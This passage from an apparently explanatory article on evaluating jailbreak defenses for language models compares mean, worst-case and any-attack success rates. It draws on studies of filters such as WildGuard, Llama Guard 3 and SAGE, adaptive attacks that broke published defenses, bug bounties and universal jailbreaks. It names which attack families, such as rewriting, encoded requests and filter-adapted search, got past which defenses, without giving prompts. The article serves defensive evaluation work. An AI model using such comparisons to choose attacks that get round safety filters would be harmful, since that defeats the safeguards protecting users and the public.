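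They ended with three recommendations, for users who care most about security, answer quality or memory. The answer-quality and memory recommendations are the four-filter and two-filter configurations, respectively, from the earlier GPT-5.4-mini example. The security recommendation combines two filters on the prompt, a safety reminder and three filters on the response. In the table, the means and strongest rates are averages over the two models, and the five attacks form three families.

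| Recommended for | Published reduction | Mean of five attacks | Mean of three families | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 97.4% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 6% |
| Answer quality | 94.6% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 18% |
| Low memory | 86.7% | 12.5% | 18.8% | 50% |

The ranking is the same under every summary, but the gaps change a lot. The published reductions for the security and memory choices differ by 11 points, but under the strongest attack, one lets through 6% of attempts and the other lets through half.

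Besides GPT-5.4-mini, Luo and Han tested the three choices on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the same 200 HarmBench goals, few of which had been in the original set. On Gemini, the security choice has the lower mean (3.3% against 3.8% for the quality choice) but the higher strongest-attack rate (16.5% against 13%). This is odd, because the security choice includes all four of the quality choice's filters. Either the added reminder made some of the model's harmful answers harder to catch, or the difference is chance. It amounts to seven goals out of 200, and the order is the other way round on GPT-5.4-mini, so chance is a reasonable explanation. (The published reduction for the security choice on Gemini is 96.3%, while the listed rates give 96.7%. The order is the same with either figure.)

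The memory choice does worst on both newer models, and the strongest attack succeeds against it even more often on Gemini (57%) than on GPT-5.4-mini. Its one clear advantage is that it rejected only 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while the other two rejected between 7% and 8%.

### Single stages of the same study

Luo and Han tested prompt filters, prompt changes and response filters separately before combining them. Within each stage, the configurations rank the same by their published measure as by the plain mean. Giving families equal weight doesn't change the order of the prompt filters or the prompt changes, but it reverses the order within two pairs of response filters whose means were less than a point apart.

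Some of this stability is built in. If any filter in a set can block a prompt, adding another filter can only block more, apart from random variation in the model's answers. A larger set will then beat a smaller one inside it on every attack, and no choice of weights can reverse that. Reversals are possible only between sets that don't contain one another, such as these prompt filters:

| Prompt filter | Published reduction | Mean of five attacks | Strongest attack |
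|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and Prompt Guard 2 | 86.7% | 12.5% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Prompt Guard 2 | 82.3% | 16.8% | 49% |
| WildGuard | 79.9% | 19.1% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and perplexity filter | 76.4% | 22.6% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 70.1% | 28.5% | 63% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | 43.7% | 95% |

On average, WildGuard alone does better than gpt-oss-safeguard, a larger model from OpenAI, whether or not the latter is paired with a perplexity filter. Against the strongest attack, WildGuard does worse than both versions. That attack is ReNeLLM in every row, a rewriting attack that also ranked first in He and colleagues' comparison. It got past WildGuard more often than gpt-oss-safeguard alone on GPT-3.5 (72% against 64%) but slightly less often on Vicuna (60% against 62%). With 100 goals per model, chance could explain either gap. The reversal is better supported when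 gpt-oss-safeguard has the perplexity filter, because WildGuard then does worse by 13 points on Vicuna and 17 on GPT-3.5.

The response filters divide more sharply, according to whether they include WildGuard. The strongest attack succeeds between 51% and 63% of the time against each of the eight sets that include it, and at least 87% of the time against each of the five that don't. The published ranking reflects this division except in the earlier example, where WildGuard alone did worse than three other filters on average but better on the strongest attack. All the other sets without WildGuard already rank below every set that includes it.

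The methods that change the prompt show that a defense can reduce the average attack success rate and still do little against the strongest attack. Of the eight configurations, the one with the best average adds examples of refusals and then a safety reminder. Its published reduction is 30.5%, and Luo and Han picked it as the security choice for that stage. Attacks succeed against it 66.9% of the time on average, but the strongest succeeds 99% of the time. Ranked by the strongest attack, it falls from first place to fifth, although the new order hardly matters because that attack succeeds at least 94% of the time against all eight. None of them is much use alone against someone who knows which attack to choose.

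### Choosing attacks before adding the defense

Luo and Han acknowledge that choosing attacks based on their results against undefended models may miss those that work best against a particular defense. They considered choosing attacks separately for each defense, which could look like picking them to make that defense fail, and testing every attack against every defense, which would have cost too much. They ask readers to interpret the results with their selection method in mind.

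In the JailbreakRadar results, which cover every pair of attack and defense, the choice of attack changes how the defenses rank. The strongest attack without a defense, introduced by Andriushchenko and colleagues, succeeds 87% of the time. It succeeds 0% of the time against Prompt-Guard, 6% against Erase and 10% against Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 therefore ranks last of the three on that attack alone, but first when each defense is tested against the attack that is strongest against it.

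Choosing the attack from each family that succeeds most often without a defense, as Luo and Han roughly did, is safer but does not remove the problem. In JailbreakRadar, this selects five attacks, whose success rates fall by an average of 68% under Erase, 64% under Prompt-Guard and 53% under Llama Guard 3, so Llama Guard 3 still ranks last. The five include the attacks that get past each of the three defenses most often, so the selected results contain the information needed for the opposite ranking, but averaging loses it.

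CASCADE's averages also mix several kinds of attacker, because budgets range from 5 attempts per goal for one of its five attacks to 80 for another. The judge, HarmBench's classifier, matched Luo and Han's own labels on 82% of sampled responses from undefended models and 90% from defended ones. Because a percentage reduction depends on the ratio between the defended and undefended rates, the judge's errors may not cancel.

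### Two defenses that each win under one attack

A July 2026 paper, *Depth, Not Breadth*, reports a reversal in the ranking of two defenses that no choice of summary can settle. The defenses are Llama Guard 3 and SAGE, which tells the model to assess a request before answering it. SAGE's developers had reported that it stopped 99% of attacks on average. The new tests ran two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, each with 100 attempts per goal on 100 HarmBench goals. One was Best-of-N, the random-variation attack from earlier sections, and the other repeatedly sent an encoded version of the request.

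| Attack | No defense | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 89% | 3% | 16% |
| Encoded request | 95% | 67% | 13% |

With no defense, the two attacks look almost equally strong. A researcher who tested the defenses only with Best-of-N would recommend SAGE, but testing only with the encoded request would put Llama Guard 3 far ahead.

The paper reports two more tests of both defenses. Across all four tests, Llama Guard 3 has a lower mean attack success rate than SAGE (23% against 38%) and a lower strongest-attack rate (57% against 74%). But the mean depends on which attacks are included. If an evaluator added five variants of Best-of-N with the same success rates as the original, SAGE would have the lower mean, at 18.4% against 19.0%, though its strongest-attack rate would still be 74%.

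Another reversal in the paper depends on how attempts are counted. On Gemma-2-9B, another open model, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts with the encoded request, and Llama Guard 3 stopped 95.6%. But when each goal was tried 100 times, at least one attempt succeeded on 12 goals under SAGE and on 10 under Llama Guard 3, so SAGE offers no more protection against someone who keeps trying.

The authors put several limits on these findings:

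- The four models they tested are all open, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the table above covers only one of them. On the two others of similar size, SAGE lost 17 and 12 goals to the encoded request, and Llama Guard 3 lost 9 and 10.
- Many of the successes were mild. Of the 67 goals lost under SAGE, only 24 produced a response with practically useful details.
- They corrected an error in their encoding partway through the project. Two repeats with the corrected version gave 61 and 59 goals in place of 67.
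- They used one judge, and expect the absolute rates to change with another. When they tried a different judge on the earlier results, SAGE's failures remained, although their number changed by up to ten goals.

They also tested whether filters like Llama Guard 3 generally reverse the ranking of attacks. They reject that claim because the expected order appeared in only four of six combinations of model and filter. The large gap under the encoded request on Llama-3.1-8B is well supported, but it doesn't establish a general ranking of SAGE and Llama Guard 3.

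### Twelve defenses tested again

The comparisons so far mostly use attacks that take no account of the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defenses using large budgets and adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defense being tested. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defenses, but in the new tests most had rates above 90%. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so mistakes by an automated judge cannot explain the difference.

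An adaptive attack succeeded against circuit breakers, one of the 12 defenses, on 100% of the HarmBench goals tested. Three other defenses looked strong on a static prompt injection test, with attack success rates of 1% or 2%, but adaptive attacks raised those rates to 95% or more.

A strong enough set of ordinary attacks can sometimes expose a weak defense without adaptive attacks. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), one of the 12 defenses, adds a protective string to the prompt. Luo and Han had already tested it with the same five ordinary attacks they used on every defense, and it lowered success rates by only 2.2% on average on the models they tested.

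Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers should not be used to rank the defenses. They generally followed each original paper's evaluation, so the tests differ between defenses, with some covering jailbreaks and others prompt injection. They also chose the attack they expected to work best against each defense. The lowest attack success rate in the main results was 71%, against one filter, but that filter isn't necessarily the best of the 12 defenses, because a different attack or more computation might have raised the rate. The results do show that each of the original near-zero rates was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

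The team also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defenses. On a selected subset of defenses and scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human testers as a group succeeded in 100%.

A case counted toward the 100% as soon as one person succeeded, so the figure rises with the number of attempts, as ASR@K does. The comparison shows that a defense which survives one automated attack may still fail when many people try, and these testers had only limited information about the systems they were attacking. It doesn't show that a typical tester beats the search, or that 500 separate runs of the search would have stopped at 69%. Since the subset was selected, neither percentage estimates how often such attacks succeed in general. Nasr and colleagues limited their conclusion about human testers to the time of writing, which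 is now more than a year ago.

Besides rates, the competition produced counts of successful attacks, with 265 on one defense and 178 on another. Without the number of attempts on each, the counts cannot show which defense was easier to break, because the first may have attracted more people.

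## Should robustness mean the average or the worst case?

After adaptive attacks broke most of those 12 defenses, it is tempting to dismiss averages altogether. The argument against them has three steps:

1. A claim that a system is robust concerns an attacker who chooses which attack to use.
2. A mean success rate describes an attacker who picks an attack at random.
3. A low mean therefore does not support the claim.

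There is a reasonable objection to each step, and some of them limit what the argument proves.

### Attackers who choose and attackers who copy

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack works. Random testing is weak evidence of that. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but someone who deliberately searches for one may find it.

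The objection to using the worst case is that many people who misuse chatbots just paste in a prompt they found online and give up if it fails. To estimate how much harm they do, we need the mean attack success rate (ASR), weighted by how often attackers use each attack. Suppose 95% of attempts use an old template that works 1% of the time, and 5% use an attack that works 60% of the time. About 4% of all attempts succeed, so the strongest attack's ASR of 60% would overstate the success rate of everyday misuse about fifteenfold.

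The weights are hard to estimate. No published study appears to have measured them, and a provider can't reliably estimate them from its own logs because an undetected jailbreak looks like ordinary use. The weights can also change quickly. One public post could be enough to make half of the template users in the example switch to the better attack, which would raise the success rate from 4% to 32% even though neither attack had improved.

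The objection does show that a weighted mean is the right estimate of everyday misuse, if someone can measure the weights. That estimate is useful for a service where each failure does little damage, but much less useful where one skilled attacker could do most of the harm.

### Averages as evidence of partial progress

The second step can seem unfair to researchers who report a mean, since few of them believe that attackers choose jailbreaks at random. They may only want to show that a defense has improved, and the worst-case success rate can hide that improvement.

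Olivier and Raj (2023) make this case for image classifiers in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*. They imagine a defense that removes 99% of the harmful alterations around every image. An attacker can still find one of the remaining 1%, so the defense scores 0% in the worst case, the same as no defense.

They propose measuring how rare successful alterations are. One version starts with a random pattern of small changes to the image and finds how many of its n values an attack must be free to revise before it succeeds. If k successful patterns are scattered at random, this number is roughly n − log₂ k, plus a constant. Removing 99% of the successful patterns therefore raises it by only about seven, in small photographs that have 3,072 values each.

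Olivier and Raj found that most of the defenses that strong attacks had already broken did not make successful alterations any rarer, so a worst-case score of zero was fair for those defenses. But training on modified copies of images did make successful alterations rarer without improving the worst-case score, which means that score can miss partial progress.

This argument for averages is weaker than it seems. Olivier and Raj considered judging a model by how many weak and strong attacks it resists, and rejected the idea. A defense could score well on that measure by making successful inputs harder for particular attacks to find, without removing any of those inputs.

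For jailbreaks, a closer equivalent is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, cutting that chance from 10% to 0.1% raises the average number of attempts needed from 10 to 1,000. That is a real obstacle for an attacker the provider may ban, but much less of one for an attacker who can copy a prompt that already works.

### When every system fails

Even if a low mean does not support a claim of robustness, the worst case may be no more informative. Attackers can keep inventing attacks, so the worst-case success rate over all of them tends toward 100%, and if every system scores about the same, the measure cannot help anyone choose between them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

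The usual answer is to limit the attacker. Nasr and colleagues explain that formal definitions of security in cryptography cover every attacker who satisfies certain assumptions about computing power. Carlini and colleagues also consider limits necessary, because an attacker who may alter an image without limit should succeed 100% of the time. They therefore recommend reporting how large an alteration the attack needed. Jailbreak researchers can likewise report either the success rate at a fixed budget or the effort required to reach a fixed success rate.

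Dai and colleagues conclude instead in *Position* that defenses should come with a way to recover quickly from new attacks, since no developer can anticipate every one. Neither a mean nor a maximum measures this recovery time, which runs from the appearance of an attack to an update that stops it.

A maximum is also noisier than a mean and tends to be too high when test sets are small. It can make a model look more robust when its developers test very little, because a team that runs three weak attacks will usually report a lower maximum than a team that runs thirty.

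The mean has the opposite problem, since a team can lower it by adding attacks that never work. The maximum is easier to correct, because anyone who finds a stronger attack within the stated budget can show that the published figure was too low. With a mean, people would have to argue about how much weight the new attack should get. Still, two maximums are comparable only if both teams put similar effort into finding attacks, so evaluators should use a common minimum set of attacks and then add attacks adapted to each defense.

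### What a break costs

Researchers who reject the plain mean disagree about what should replace it. Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defense breaks under the strongest adaptive attack, and say they are not studying how hard it is to break. In their view, a defense that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks require more effort than they are worth. If one model complies on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, both have an ASR of 100% within ten attempts, although breaking the second took ten times the effort.

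Their results show why this matters and why researchers still have to choose between averages and worst cases. Three attacks reached a 100% success rate on a model without safety training, but to succeed on half the goals, templates needed 9 trillion arithmetic operations per goal and gradient search needed 59 trillion. The next table gives the same measure for Qwen3-4B with and without extra safety training.

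| Attack | Ordinary version | Extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 21 trillion | 25 trillion |
| PAIR | 31 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Gradient search | never reached half | 189 trillion |

The extra training increased the compute needed for two attacks and reduced it for the third. An attacker would use the attack that needs the least, so the compute needed in the worst case rose only from 21 to 25 trillion operations. The compute requirements can't be averaged, because one of them has no finite value.

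These attacks also take too little compute to deter anyone. Gradient search took the most, and testing it on 200 goals took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per goal. Measuring the effort an attack takes is useful for judging security only when that effort is high enough for an attacker to notice. For the best-protected systems, most of that effort may be expert time.

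Maple, Kumar and Tapwal want defenders to see the whole distribution of an attack's success rates across its settings, as well as the best result. In their example, one attack has a best success rate of 80% and another 50%. They assume the first is more sensitive to its settings, so it averages 16% across them, while the second averages 40%. The first attack is therefore stronger only for someone who knows how to configure it.

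### What companies and institutes report

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards with several kinds of evidence about attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* gives success rates for single and repeated attempts, while Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 summarizes how severe the known jailbreaks are. The AI Security Institute reports how much expert time attacks took, and Davies, who leads its red team, gave some of those figures in a December 2025 talk.

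| Published figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks | How often does the model resist prompts written to beat earlier models? |
| Prompt injections succeeded in 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts | How often does an attacker who can retry get through? |
| Four outside teams found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria | Could these teams find a serious jailbreak with the time and access they had? |
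| Time to jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models | How long do skilled testers need to find a method that works? |
| Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1 | Does any known jailbreak fall in the worst category? |

The first figure is an average over stored prompts. OpenAI used it in its public announcement, comparing the new model's 91.5% with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives a 95% interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for the new model and says that attacker models wrote the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models. This makes the older model look worse than it would on a neutral set, so the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. As a useful precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data.

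The same card includes a harder test, in which attackers adapt over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. The failure rate is therefore a form of ASR@K, and OpenAI plots it against n. This rate is closer than the 91.5% figure to what a determined attacker could achieve, although both tests leave out the classifiers that protect the deployed product.

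For prompt injection, the card again gives both kinds of figure. On OpenAI's internal test of instructions hidden in outside content, the model resisted 99.79% of individual queries, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. On a different test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0%. Both show an improvement, but a reader who saw only the first would think almost no attacks succeed. The tests used different attacks, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole difference.

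Refusal rates also need a check on harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also allowed fewer benign requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

### Hours of testing and universal jailbreaks

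Government testers and companies increasingly look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. In May 2025, Anthropic described the most worrying ones as extracting detailed and accurate answers to most questions within a domain, which means a single attack with an ASR above 50% in that domain. This focus makes sense for biological weapons, where OpenAI expects an attacker to need help with many steps and is less concerned about one answer getting past its safeguards.

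The AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies reported times of 10 minutes and 7 hours, which is about the same ratio. Since the testers succeeded against every model, a success rate would have shown no progress. Davies also reported that protection can vary greatly by type of request, with jailbreaks taking about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

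Testing in 2026 produced similar times. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the AI Security Institute's team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice in about six hours. But each such figure is a single observation from a very experienced team, and another team might take much longer or succeed by luck within an hour. The time people need also doesn't limit what software can do, and in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks.

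Testing hours are harder to interpret when testers find nothing. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Anthropic's bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours before launch. If every hour of testing had the same chance of success, finding none in 1,000 hours would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 334 hours. At that rate, a thousand equally skilled people working at once would find the first in about 20 minutes on average. Within days of the launch, a well-known jailbreaker announced a way around the safeguards, though the announcement does not establish that the method was universal.

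OpenAI's card reports that part of its automated testing used about 200,000 GPU hours, counting only the model under attack. That total covers the whole search, so it is not an estimate of the compute needed to find one jailbreak. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI's testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers cannot.

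### Rating the worst known jailbreak

Anthropic has proposed a scale that rates each cyber jailbreak by its consequences. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and the rating depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
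- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

Anthropic adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. For example, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was unknown, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it.

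The scale accounts for what a jailbreak gives an attacker, which may differ enormously between two jailbreaks that each work on 60% of goals. But the claim about Fable 5.1 is still a maximum over the jailbreaks that Anthropic knows about. It does not rule out jailbreaks at the next level down, and a developer that searched less thoroughly could more easily make the same claim.

### A reporting template

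An evaluation can report most of these quantities together. Suppose a developer adds a filter to a chatbot and tests it with four attacks on 200 distinct goals, running the model at its normal temperature. The assumed attacker is an outsider with an ordinary account who knows how the filter works but cannot see the model's weights, and who can make 50 calls per goal with each attack. One of the attacks is a search that an engineer spent three days adapting to the filter, using a separate set of goals.

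Every attack makes all 50 calls, even after a success. An automated judge flags responses that look harmful, and people read every flagged response. The table shows how many goals each attack succeeded on.

| Attack | Confirmed on first call | Flagged within 50 | Confirmed within 50 | Confirmed ASR@50 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (baseline) | 0 | 21 | 2 | 1% (0.3–3.6%) |
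| Public templates | 1 | 23 | 4 | 2% (0.8–5.0%) |
| Random variation | 1 | 33 | 16 | 8% (5.0–12.6%) |
| Rewriting after refusals | 2 | 46 | 30 | 15% (10.7–20.6%) |
| Search adapted to the filter | 8 | 82 | 70 | 35% (28.7–41.8%) |

The baseline does not count toward the summaries, which give the four attacks equal weight:

| Summary | One call per attack | 50 calls per attack | 95% interval at 50 calls |
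|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5% | 15% | 12–18% |
| Strongest attack | 4% | 35% | 29–42% |
| Any attack | 5% | 42% | 35–49% |

Calculating the any-attack figures requires the result for each goal. Within 50 calls, exactly one attack succeeded on 56 goals, two on 20 and three on 8, so at least one attack succeeded on 84 of the 200 goals. The interval for the mean also depends on these counts, because different attacks' results on the same goal are not independent.

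Trying all four attacks takes up to 200 calls per goal, so the any-attack rate reflects a larger budget than the strongest-attack rate. To separate the two effects, the developer runs the adapted search alone for 200 calls, and it succeeds on 39% of goals. The extra calls therefore account for four of the seven percentage points between 35% and 42%, and using different attacks accounts for the other three.

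The judge's errors also affect the mean. The judge flagged 184 of the 800 combinations of goal and attack as successes, but people confirmed only 120, so relying on the judge alone would have raised the mean from 15% to 23%. Most flags were false for public templates but correct for the adapted search. People also read all the responses for 60 randomly chosen unflagged combinations and found no missed successes. At 95% confidence, the judge could still have missed successes in up to about 5% of the 616 unflagged combinations, which would raise the mean to nearly 19%.

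Experienced testers spend 80 hours looking for one method that works on more than half of the goals and find none. This doesn't rule out a rate of one discovery every 27 hours. The filter also blocks 9 of 250 harmless requests. To claim that the filter caused any improvement, the developer would need the same tables for the chatbot without it.

A fair summary would be that, with 50 calls per goal, the strongest of four attacks succeeded on 35% of 200 goals (95% interval 29–42%), and for 42% of the goals, at least one of the four succeeded. The developer could also have advertised the four attacks' mean success rate after one call per goal, which was 1.5%.
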